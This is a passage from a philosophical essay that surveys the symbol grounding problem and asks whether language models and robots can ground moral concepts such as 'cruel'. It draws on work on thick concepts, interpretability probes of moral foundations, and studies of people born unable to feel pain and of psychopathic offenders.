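He aimed this only at symbol systems, in which explicit rules combine tokens according to their shapes and one can interpret the whole systematically. Searle's argument also covers neural networks, as Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out, and Harnad, unlike Searle, offered a solution. It couldn't consist of simply plugging a camera into a finished reasoning program, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is most of the difficulty. He proposed building upwards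 from the senses:

- An iconic representation is an internal copy of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By laying one copy over another, a system can judge how alike two views are. It can tell things apart in this way without knowing what any of them is.
- A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things one might confuse with them, such as mules. With it, the system can give every horse the same name. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections.
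- A symbolic representation combines names that already have this kind of backing. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, then "zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, inherits their grounding. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise the first one she met.

The ward robot might similarly learn to recognise patients and yellow wristbands by sight, and then be told that a patient with a yellow wristband is likely to fall. It could pick out such patients at once.

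In Harnad's account, meaning arises when a system can combine its names into descriptions. An icon by itself has no more meaning than the image in a camera, and a system that reliably produces a name in front of horses isn't yet stating that something is a horse. Harnad proposed testing a candidate by checking that it is a symbol system and that it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He accepted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning.

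Much of this was good engineering advice, since neural networks did become very good at learning to recognise horses. But Harnad's network learns from feedback that includes the right names, which somebody who already knows what horses are must provide. The scheme also works best for words whose instances have a recognisable look or sound. (Deceptive replies don't, and whether moral words can be grounded in some other way is a further question.)

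### No meaning from the designer

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned the worry about the teacher into a formal requirement, the zero semantic commitment condition. A solution must not install meanings in a machine beforehand or let anyone upload them from outside. The designer may provide sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, as long as these don't involve meaning. In a 2005 review, they examined eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them violated the condition.

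Their own proposal, which Taddeo and Floridi set out in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), begins with what a machine does. Their example is a small robot that moves around a laboratory. It contains two connected machines, M1 and M2, and works like this:

1. M1 deals with the surroundings. When the robot turns left by 32 degrees, the turn puts M1 into a particular internal state.
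2. M1 passes that state to M2, which registers it less finely. M2 can't distinguish 32 degrees from 15, so it receives something like "turn left".
3. M2 takes an unused symbol from its supply and pairs it with the state. Any symbol would have done.
4. M2 stores the pair. If the same kind of state arrives again, M2 uses the stored symbol instead of a new one.

If e is the robot's interaction with its surroundings, M1's internal state is f(e) and the symbol is g(f(e)). The symbol's first meaning is that internal state and, through it, the actions that produce the state. The purpose of those actions doesn't matter, so a robot that turned left by accident would ground its symbol just as well as one that meant to.

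Early versions of the robot would not reuse their symbols consistently. Taddeo and Floridi suppose that the robots learn to do so by strengthening the pairings that occur most often. They also suppose that robots with this ability get more energy from their surroundings and so survive. The robots then learn to communicate. One sends a symbol when a predator approaches, and those that respond by hiding survive to use the symbol again. Over many generations, the population develops a shared vocabulary.

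It is doubtful that this satisfies Taddeo and Floridi's own condition. They stipulate that some places reward stable pairings, and an engineer who ran the simulation would have to decide where and how much. They answer that the selection comes from the environment and not from a supervisor, but in a simulation the engineer makes the environment. Another problem is that the robot can't make a mistake in the early stages, because a symbol stands for whatever state M1 was in when M2 chose it. A predator warning can be false, but by then the symbol is already supposed to have its meaning. Taddeo and Floridi acknowledge that their semantics is minimal and doesn't deal with truth. They describe a design that engineers could implement, but report no experiment with it.

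Luc Steels did run experiments. In Talking Heads, which began in 1999, software agents took turns controlling pairs of cameras aimed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. The agent acting as speaker chose a shape and looked for a category that set it apart from the others, such as being on the left or being red. If it had no suitable category or no word for one, it made one up. The hearer then guessed which shape the speaker had in mind. Both agents strengthened the associations that led to a correct guess and weakened those that didn't. After many games the population shared a set of words, although nobody had given them a vocabulary or a list of categories. Steels announced the conclusion in the title of a 2008 chapter, *The symbol grounding problem has been solved. So what's next?*

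Selmer Bringsjord, whose theorem-proving robots reasoned about life support, argued in a 2015 reply that the problem remains unsolved. He mainly criticized Taddeo and Floridi's design. He accepted that such a robot could connect its symbols to what it perceives and use them for simple communication. But he took Harnad's problem to be the one posed by the Chinese Room, which is to build something that understands language as a person does, and agents that agree on a word for "red" fall far short of that.

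Steels and Bringsjord were largely working on different problems. Vincent Müller, in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, traces the traditional problem to Searle and asks how a system can acquire meaning when its central processor only follows syntax. If one accepts Searle's argument in full, it can't, and no experiment with robots will change that. Müller finds this unsatisfactory and welcomes attempts like Floridi's to state the problem more clearly.

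Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* (2009), wanted to state the problem in a form that evidence could settle. They ask what kinds of problem a system can solve if its internal representations have to meet a given condition, such as every symbol having a fixed meaning. Their examples of problems that seem to need understanding include explaining that a zebra is like a horse with stripes and saying which letter an upside-down M resembles, without the programmer having supplied the answer. They also warn against defining a symbol's meaning as whatever situations cause the system to produce it, because every symbol in every machine would then be grounded.

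### Models that learn from text

Language models answer questions like these easily after training mostly on text, which is roughly what Harnad's footnote described, but they are not symbol systems in his sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that a model first splits a text into words or parts of words and represents each as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector for "play" depends on the surrounding words, so it differs between "the children play" and "theatrical play". Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The grounding problem then becomes the question of what connects a vector to children or theatres.

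Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, Bender and Koller expect it to fail because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

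Current models do well on questions like the one about the bear, so failure in an emergency is no longer a good sign that a system lacks meaning. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus learned from only two people's messages, while current models were trained on many accounts of bears. They could add that many models now learn from images and human feedback as well as form. Both replies are fair, but the first suggests that enough text can substitute for much experience, at least for giving useful answers.

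Harnad's view has changed little. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he describes a language model as a "super-dictionary" that can extend a definition for as long as a reader needs. Readers who have grounded enough words through their senses can learn new ones from it, but the model remains ungrounded. He also mentions "MinSets", the smallest sets of words needed to define every other word in a dictionary. He bets that a super-dictionary would need about as many of these basic words as an ordinary one. If so, grounding a model would require connecting only a small part of its vocabulary to the world.

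Mollo and Millière think that much of this dispute comes from using one word for five things:

- referential grounding, which connects an internal state to the thing it is about
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects words to perception and action
- relational grounding, which connects words to one another
- communicative grounding, by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other
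- epistemic grounding, which connects a system's statements to a store of knowledge

Mollo and Millière argue that the original problem concerns reference, and that a system can refer to things without having a body. Like Ruth Millikan, they hold that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so because of how it was selected. On this view, even if predicting words selects only for facts about text, developers favour true answers when they train a model further on human judgements, so the states that produce those answers acquire a function that concerns the world. Mollo and Millière also argue that adding a camera does not guarantee reference, because a model that learns which captions go with which images may have learned only how two kinds of input correlate.

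Schüle disagrees about this later training. He thinks it controls what a model says without greatly changing its internal representations, and he points out that earlier models had similar semantic abilities before developers used such methods. The difficulty Fodor raised with his frog also applies here. Raters reward answers they believe, which are not always true. If a state was selected because its answers convinced people, it isn't clear whether its function is to track the facts or the raters' opinions.

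Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), look outside the model, to the speakers whose words it learns from. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm", because they belong to a community in which others can tell the difference. Someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer to him, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. The text that a model learns from also has this kind of history. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the name "Peano" in the sand, the marks would refer to no one.

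On this account, a model could refer to elms without any special internal connection to them, and without anyone having rewarded it for true answers about trees. It needs to count as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether that takes an intention to use words as others do, and whether models have such intentions. The account also sets a low standard for understanding, since a patient can refer to a drug after hearing its name once, even if she has no idea what it does.

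Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept much of this but draw a less generous conclusion. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map onto one another, to compare two routes from a situation to a judgement about it. People can rely on their own contact with the world. A language model starts from what people have already written, and its output has to match what someone in contact with the world would judge. They conclude that models "circumvent" the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by drawing on content that people have grounded. This fits the zero semantic commitment condition, which forbids taking meanings from anyone who already has them. The condition is reasonable for an explanation of how meaning began, but it is strange to apply it to every later speaker, since a child who learns "elm" from her parents breaks it too.

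### Recovering space, colour and direction

Experiments can show how much of the world's structure a model picks up from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave nearly 40,000 place names to Llama 2, a family of models trained on text, and recorded the network's internal activity. They fitted a linear formula to convert this activity into latitude and longitude, then tested it on places left out of the fitting. For the largest model, the formula accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in location. It did noticeably worse when they left out whole regions, so part of its success came from fitting the rough location of each country.

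This counts against Harnad's image of the merry-go-round, since the text turns out to contain a good part of the map. But the researchers, not the model, had the real coordinates and used them to fit the formula. In Mollo and Millière's terms, the model had relational grounding.

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for colour. They took 330 colour chips that people had named and measured how far apart the named colours are in a space designed to match human vision. They then compared these distances with those between the corresponding words inside text-trained models. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. A person born blind can learn the same relations from conversation, including that orange lies between red and yellow. Most people would say she knows a lot about colour and, as Mandelkern and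 Linzen's account implies, refers to red when she uses the word, though she can't pick out a red thing by looking.

If a model has correctly learned how words relate to each other, connecting a few of them to the world might be enough to ground the rest, as the idea of MinSets suggests. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed models a few small text grids, each with a 1 marking a position among 0s, labelled "left". They then asked the models to label grids whose correct label was a word they hadn't been shown, such as "right". They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes. Small models, with as few as 124 million parameters, struggled, but GPT-3, with 175 billion, extended the mapping to several new words.

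The researchers also rotated the directions, so that "left" might label positions at the top, to check that a model wasn't just repeating associations from its training text. A good learner should cope with rotation, which preserves the relations between the words, but fail when the words are assigned at random. This is a small version of Putnam's permutation, because the relations fit several arrangements equally well and a few labelled examples are needed to tell which one is in use. The grids were still made of text, so a critic can say that the model connected symbols to other symbols.

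More recent work has found that text falls short on the senses and movement. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) had models from OpenAI and Google rate about 4,442 words on two sets of scales that people had already used, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. Some scales concerned properties such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others concerned how much people experience what the word refers to by sight or smell, or by moving a particular part of the body. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on the sensory scales, and least close on the movement scales. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual scales.

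One would expect that pattern if Harnad was right about the senses, and it suggests that the missing part is specific to each sense. But in a 2024 study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues, GPT models judged how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were, and they agreed well with people in all six areas tested. GPT-4's training on images brought no particular advantage for colour. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps may have changed. Neither study tests reference, because a model could misjudge how much people use their feet when they dance and still refer to dancing.

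Shuyu Wu, Ziqiao Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small models on conversations between adults and children, then looked inside them for the connection between words and things. Each object had two unrelated symbols, one for its presence in the scene and one for the spoken word, so the models could link a book in the scene to the word "book" only by learning how the two occurred together. The models learned the link, and the researchers traced it to components in the middle layers that carry information from the scene to the point where the model predicts the word. This is close to the mechanism Harnad hoped neural networks would provide, although here the scene reached the models as ready-made symbols.

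Robots remove that limitation. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported on RT-2, a model trained first on images and text from the web and then on recordings of robots at work, so that it produced movements of a robot arm in the same way as it produced words. In about 6,000 trials, it succeeded in 62 per cent of tasks involving objects, settings or instructions new to the robot, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier system without the web training. For instance, it could pick up a bag about to fall off a table, though no robot recording covered that request.

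For objects like these, RT-2 met part of Harnad's behavioural test, because it could find and act on the things that its words refer to. The result also supports the idea that what a model learns from the web becomes useful once the model is connected to a body. Searle would not have counted this as understanding. The model receives the camera's picture and sends the arm's instructions, both as numbers, so he could take its place with a very long rulebook and never learn that there was a bag. He could make the same objection even if the robot had succeeded every time.

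## Whether moral words can be grounded, and whether that takes feeling

RT-2 could match the word "bag" to what its camera saw because bags look roughly alike. Colour words are easier still, since a few numbers from a camera are enough to sort most red things from the rest. "Cruel" is harder because cruel acts need not look alike. It is cruel for a boy to pull the legs off a spider, for an official to refuse to tell a family where their son is buried, or for a nurse to let a patient wait all weekend for a good test result out of dislike, but these acts have no shape, sound or movement in common. An act can also look just like a cruel one without being cruel, as when a nurse pushes a needle into the arm of a screaming child.

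Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, uses vaccination to show why a measurable substitute for suffering isn't enough. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it never to make anyone frown or cry. That rule would stop the robot from vaccinating children. She could add an exception, but the robot would still be following a substitute, and it would go wrong in the next case nobody had listed.

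Stevan Harnad proposed that a neural network learn the features that distinguish a category from the things it resembles. The features that distinguish cruelty from vaccination include what the agent wants, what the victim feels and whether anything justifies the act. We could also try to define "cruelty" using words that a machine has already grounded, as Harnad defined "zebra" using "horse" and "stripes". "Causing suffering without good reason" is a fair first attempt. But to apply this definition, a machine would have to tell good reasons from bad ones, which is itself a moral judgment.

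### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept, along with "kind", "tactful", "selfish" and "boorish". According to Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying such a concept somehow involves both evaluation and "a substantial amount of non-evaluative description". Thin concepts, such as "wrong", "good" and "ought", carry much less description. If a nurse says that a visitor's remark was wrong, we learn that she is against it but not what kind of remark it was. If she calls it cruel, we also learn that it was likely to hurt someone.

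The dispute is about whether the description and the evaluation can be separated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the term "reductive" for the view that they can. R. M. Hare, who held a view of this kind, pointed out that one can understand an insulting word for a nationality, and know exactly whom it applies to, without despising anyone. Simon Blackburn added that with many supposedly thick words, the attitude is in the speaker's tone, not the word's meaning. If they are right, engineers could teach a machine the descriptive part of "cruel" and decide separately whether to make it oppose cruelty.

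John McDowell's disentangling argument, from 1981, is the best-known objection to the idea that a moral word's descriptive part can be separated from its evaluative part. McDowell imagines an outsider who joins a community and hears its members use a moral word, but doesn't know what they admire or object to when they use it. If the descriptive part were separable, she could learn to spot some feature and then apply the word to new cases as well as they do. McDowell saw no reason to expect such a feature. To an outsider, the cases might have nothing in common. Philosophers call this shapelessness, and *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) examines its role in the view that thick concepts are "irreducibly thick".

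Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam agreed with McDowell, but they did not require an outsider to adopt the community's outlook. Williams allowed that a sympathetic anthropologist could follow, and even predict, a community's use of a word by imagining her way into that outlook. Putnam's example was "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised him without having to add that he is a bad teacher, while a historian can use the same word to explain why a king's subjects rebelled. In Putnam's view, the historian still has to see, at least in imagination, what was objectionable about the king.

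Blackburn was willing to accept shapelessness. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them, yet a word tied to laughter would still apply to them all. On his account, a word tied to disapproval can work the same way. This is a good reply, but it makes the engineer's job harder, because the machine now needs a way to predict disapproval.

A trained classifier is something like McDowell's outsider. Suppose a network learns from thousands of descriptions of acts that people have labeled "cruel" or "not cruel", and then labels new descriptions as people would. Nobody has made the network oppose cruelty, so its success would count against the claim that only those who share an outlook can apply the word to new cases. That success would count much less against Williams, because the network may have learned to model the outlook of the people who supplied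 the labels, as the anthropologist does.

The written descriptions also help the network more than they appear to. Whoever wrote "he taunted the boy about his stammer" had already chosen the facts that matter and picked a verb that implies the act was wrong. A video of the same scene would be a harder test, and cases where people dispute the labels themselves would be harder still. In 1850, most schoolteachers would have labeled caning a child "not cruel", and a network trained on their labels would have given the same answer. A parent who called it cruel was also extending the word to a new case, but her answer would have been scored as wrong against the teachers' labels.

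### A base for learned norms

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, says that a machine that learns its norms only from other people's behaviour depends on "epistemic luck". If its moral beliefs are true, that is because it happened to receive good data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, received bad data in 2016. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a cancer and also said that it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down. The Chicago surveys on telling patients that they have cancer give another example. A ward robot that copied doctors in 1961 would have learned to withhold the diagnosis, while the same robot in 1979 would have learned to tell patients the truth.

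Olson thinks that a machine should have a small set of very general moral attitudes, such as an attitude against harming others, which it does not hold on the strength of its data. It then faces what Olson calls the norm grounding problem:

Some norms have only empirical support ("people here say that one should do this"). The task is to find a justification that connects such a norm N₁ to a moral first principle M₁, or to another norm N₂ that is already connected to one.

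For instance, the ward robot learns from the staff that people shouldn't shout at patients. Shouting frightens ill people, which harms them, and harming people is wrong, so this norm rests on a principle. The robot also learns that visitors should sign in at the desk in blue ink. No principle supports blue ink over black, so the robot should treat this as a local custom and drop it if the custom changes. If an angry visitor says that a group of patients deserves to be hated, the robot can record that some people think so without adopting the view.

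Olson uses "grounding" to mean connecting a norm to a reason, whereas Harnad used it to mean connecting a symbol to the thing it is about. Solving Olson's problem also requires solving Harnad's, because a robot can't work out that shouting harms patients unless something connects "harm" to what happens to them. Olson acknowledges that learning what counts as harming someone would take a lot of experience of the world.

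To measure a machine's dependence on luck, Olson adapts a task that psychologists use with children. The machine first learns from a set of correctly labelled acts. It then learns from a second set with reversed labels, such as "you should hit others with a bat", and invented exceptions, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". A machine with a moral base should revise its judgments about conventions but keep those about harm. Some language models would probably do badly, since a few contrary examples made Baines and colleagues' models depart from their charter. However, the rule in that case was about assigning ships' crews, which has little to do with morality.

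The test rewards firm adherence to first principles, which is good only if those principles are right. If a hospital in 1961 had installed "protect patients from distressing news" as a first principle, the robot would have passed, because no later evidence could have changed its verdicts, and it would still have been hiding diagnoses in 1979. Olson also objects that first principles encoded by engineers rest on the engineers' say-so, much as divine commands rest on God's, so they may be as empirical as anything on Twitter. Olson's partial answer is that very abstract principles depend less on a particular society's outlook. But they also settle fewer cases. From a ban on harm alone, for example, the robot couldn't determine whether withholding a diagnosis for one night is harmful.

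Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, look for the base in the machine's own experience. They begin with the set S of possible situations and the set R of possible responses. An agent could represent ethics in two ways:

- D is the set of all pairs (s, r) in which response r is ethical in situation s.
- c is a sentence that is true of a pair (s, r) if and only if r is ethical in s.

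An agent that has only D can copy the listed responses without knowing why they are ethical. D may also be infinite, in which case nobody can write it out. An agent that has c can judge new pairs and explain its judgements. Nobody can write c out either, so the agent has to infer it from a limited number of examples. Bennett and Maruyama propose that it choose the weakest sentence that exactly fits the examples, meaning the one that asserts least about what is ethical.

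On a natural reading, this principle would give the wrong result for a ward robot whose examples contained only lies the patient could have discovered. The robot would choose a ban on discoverable deception rather than on all deception, because the narrower ban fits the examples equally well and forbids less.

Their proposal about meaning is separate from this principle. They regard GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, as a real Chinese Room whose symbols relate only to one another. The agent they describe has symbols that stand for states of its own sensors and motors, and built-in drives that roughly imitate hunger and pain. It uses the same symbol when it undergoes something and when it sees another agent undergo it. Bennett and Maruyama compare this to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. If the ward robot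 had a state it tried hard to avoid, and the symbol for that state also became active when a patient was in distress, "suffering" would have a meaning for the robot that didn't come from other words.

They specified this agent but did not build it. They wanted it to learn what the majority of a population would consider most ethical, so Olson could object that its norms still depend on luck. They concede that it would be unwise to let a criminal organisation raise the agent. Their proposal could still be used to test whether first-hand states matter, by comparing a robot that has such a shared symbol with one that learned "suffering" only from text.

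### Moral concepts inside language models

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that text is enough to grasp moral concepts. On their theory, meaning is a relation in which one experience, the sign, picks out another, its object. A concept is everything that a thing signifies and everything that signifies it. A child learns "fairness" by connecting it with things such as effort, reward and favouritism, and she draws on all of these connections when she shouts "that's unfair!" Fairness itself is a "social object", made up of what everyone in a society connects with it, including their disagreements.

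People have written most of these connections down, so Pock and colleagues consider all text, taken together, a very good model of a society's shared meanings. A language model approximates that text. They think that lacking a body even helps the model, because each person's bodily experiences are different and get in the way of what people share. They conclude that a model grasps morality before anyone trains it on human feedback, and that this training removes most of what it grasped and leaves the trainers' own values.

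Pock and colleagues' account fits values better than horses, because people argue about fairness in words. They point out that it leaves out communities with strong oral traditions whose values never reached the training data. A more basic difficulty is that the account makes it hard for a model to be wrong. If a model answers that there is nothing wrong with "helping a friend spread fake news", they suggest that we might treat the answer as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society, instead of correcting it. A historian of morals might do the same, but a nurse who asks the ward robot whether to mislead a patient wants advice, not a list of the connections people have made with the word "mislead". To give advice, the robot would have to settle on one context or point of view among the many in its data, which Pock and colleagues say language models do not do.

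Researchers can look for such concepts inside a model. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models after further training to follow instructions. They based their search on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

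They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and others in which someone merely breaks a social convention. As a model reads a scenario, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which we can call h. To find a direction for care, the researchers averaged h over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over a set of contrasting ones:

v = (average of h over care scenarios) − (average of h over contrasting scenarios)

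After scaling v to length 1, they could score any new text by computing v · h, which measures how far the model's state h lies along v.

Two different sets of texts will almost always have slightly different averages, so the existence of v is unsurprising. The researchers therefore tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured the distance between the scores of the moral posts and those of a baseline of social norms, in units of the spread of the scores. Across the seven base models and five foundations, the distance at the best layer ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. In all 35 combinations, a moral post would outscore a baseline item more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The directions therefore carry over to ordinary writing, though some do so weakly.

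The base models already had these directions, so models can acquire them just by learning to predict text, as Pock and colleagues would expect. Later training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, reduced separation for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model, and made little difference in the largest Llama. So the claim that such training removes moral concepts seems to hold for only some models.

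Yu and colleagues then added a multiple of v to a model's internal state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values, replacing h with h + αv. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's ratings for that foundation rose roughly linearly as α grew and fell when α was negative. In four models they also broke the directions down into finer features, using a method that represents the model's state as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. One Llama model had separate groups of care features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. Adding the ten features closest to a foundation usually moved the ratings more than adding v did.

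These results show that the models contain information about moral topics in a simple form, and that changing this information changes what the models say. Like the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, they are good evidence that a model does more than match words on the surface. They don't show that a model normally uses the direction to reach its verdicts, because pushing a model along a direction can change its output even if it would otherwise have relied on something else. A better test would be to remove the direction and see which judgements fail.

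A direction for care also need not represent what care requires. Posts about care mention injuries, children and illness, so v may partly represent those topics. Yu and colleagues point out that a single direction can mix several concepts, which is one reason they looked for finer features. A model could also detect that a story is about suffering without being able to tell a cruel act from a painful but necessary one, so torture and vaccination might both score highly. Testing this would require pairs of stories that describe the same pain in the same vocabulary and differ only in the justification.

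The researchers also take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several independent parts, against psychologists who think it all comes down to harm. This conclusion seems hasty, because the researchers had sorted the scenarios into five kinds beforehand, and a model that can tell disloyalty from indecency might still rely on perceived harm to decide whether either is wrong.

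### What someone who has never felt pain could know

The models in these experiments learned about physical suffering from text. Many philosophers would say that they have therefore missed the main thing about it. Frank Jackson's thought experiment from 1982 is a useful way to put this. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, namely what red looks like. Now suppose that Mary has never felt pain, and that she has read everything anyone has written about it. If she then burns her hand for the first time, she will presumably learn what pain is like. The argument about moral understanding continues from there:

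1. Someone who has never felt pain does not know what pain is like.
2. What makes pain bad is what it is like.
3. So someone who has never felt pain does not know what makes it bad.
4. Nobody can fully understand why cruelty is wrong without knowing what makes pain bad.

There is a good case that pain is bad largely because it is felt. Torrance (2013) observes in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics* that a lawnmower can "suffer" from the wrong fuel only in the sense that it runs badly. A patient feels her suffering, and if she didn't, there would be much less reason to relieve it.

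The step to the claim about Mary's ignorance is weaker. Before she burned her hand, Mary knew that pain is a feeling, that people will do almost anything to end it when it is severe, and that it stops them sleeping or thinking about anything else. She also knew that people object to causing pain for these reasons. David Lewis thought that the original Mary gains no new fact when she sees red, only the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the colour. Jackson later gave up the conclusion he had drawn from the case. If Lewis was right, the Mary who burned her hand already knew what makes pain bad but lacked the ability to imagine pain. That ability could still matter a great deal on a ward, where a nurse often has to guess how much something hurts.

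Véliz gives a fuller version of the argument from feeling. Her moral zombie behaves just like a moral person but feels nothing. It gives to charity and stops stepping on your foot when you say that it hurts. Véliz doubts that your pain is why it stops, since it has no idea what hurting is. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is only following an instruction, not responding to the person's aching arms. She concludes that "entities that do not feel cannot value". For such a system, values can only be items on a list with numerical weights.

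Much of Véliz's paper concerns whether algorithms can be responsible for what they do, and part of her argument depends on motivation, which a system might lack even if it understood perfectly. She also claims that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain. But she allows that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. If someone who has only had a headache can understand the pain of childbirth, she needs to explain why nobody could understand physical pain from having felt grief or fear, or from a good description.

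The argument also covers less of morality than it seems to. The patient whose scan was not clear might never learn that the robot lied to her, and the lie might spare her some unhappiness. The lie is wrong more because of her right to make decisions about her own life than because of anything she feels. A machine without feelings might therefore be less able to understand "cruel" than "deceptive".

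One reply is that speakers can rely on other people for the meanings of their words, as people who can't tell an elm from a beech rely on those who can. In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only the joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. Someone who had never felt pain could likewise refer to pain by deferring to people who have, and perhaps a language model could too.

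This counters the claim that the word would be meaningless for such a speaker. It doesn't counter Véliz's argument, because she could reply that Burge's patient understands arthritis rather badly. Her argument depends on how well people can judge kinds of suffering they have never felt.

### People born unable to feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain feel little or no pain from injuries that would hurt anyone else. They come closest to the Mary who has never been hurt. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied how these people perceive other people's pain. Because the condition is rare, they could test only about a dozen patients, whom they compared with people who feel pain normally.

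The researchers first described painful situations in words and asked how much each would hurt. The patients' ratings did not differ from those of the comparison group. The patients were also about as likely to see pain in photographs and films of faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents in which they could not see or hear the victim's reaction, they rated the pain significantly lower than the comparison group did, their ratings varied more, and they found the clips less upsetting. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings.

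A person can therefore learn from others how much things hurt, well enough to match people who know from experience. This supports deference and suggests that a model trained on text might do well with written descriptions. First-hand experience helped with the clips that showed no reaction. A similar case on a ward would be a patient who has just trapped her fingers in a bed rail and doesn't make a sound.

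In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned a similar number of patients while they watched other people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that in both groups, watching pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which are also active when people are in pain themselves. The patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in areas near the brain's midline that help people take another's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, the researchers suggested that the patients may have used emotional perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate the sensation.

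The shared activity can be interpreted in more than one way. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions that the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important, not to pain in particular. That study found weaker responses to other people's pain when hypnosis had dulled the participants' own. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, by contrast, researchers put a fake painkilling gel on the right hands of 45 people. The participants then felt less pain in that hand but showed no less empathy for people with injured right hands. Everyone in these two experiments had felt pain before, so neither shows what a person could understand without ever having felt it.

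For Véliz's argument, it matters more that the patients are not zombies. They feel fear, sadness and pleasure, and *Pain suffering and the self* notes that images of bodily damage distress them. The results are therefore evidence against her claim, taken literally, that one needs experience of pain to understand what it means to inflict it, but not against the weaker claim that one needs to have felt something bad. The link between empathy and pain ratings gives the weaker claim some support, since the patients seem to have relied on other feelings in place of pain. Nobody has tested a person who feels nothing at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

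### Psychopathic offenders and the rules of the school

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and little concern for others. People with it are often intelligent and can discuss moral questions fluently. If feeling is necessary for moral understanding, they should understand morality less well than other people.

Psychologists have looked for such a difference with the moral-conventional task, which Olson adapts for machines. Most children say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the study as influential. The study's main finding was that the psychopathic patients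 struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart. They were also less likely to mention the victim when explaining why an act was wrong.

Unexpectedly, their mistakes were about conventions. They said that breaking a convention would be wrong even if someone in charge allowed it, but they did not treat hitting as a matter of local rules. One explanation is that they couldn't tell moral rules from conventions. Another is that patients who hoped to be released condemned everything to look as law-abiding as possible.

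Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to rule out the second explanation in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and told them that exactly half of the acts on the list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so the prisoners could no longer condemn everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

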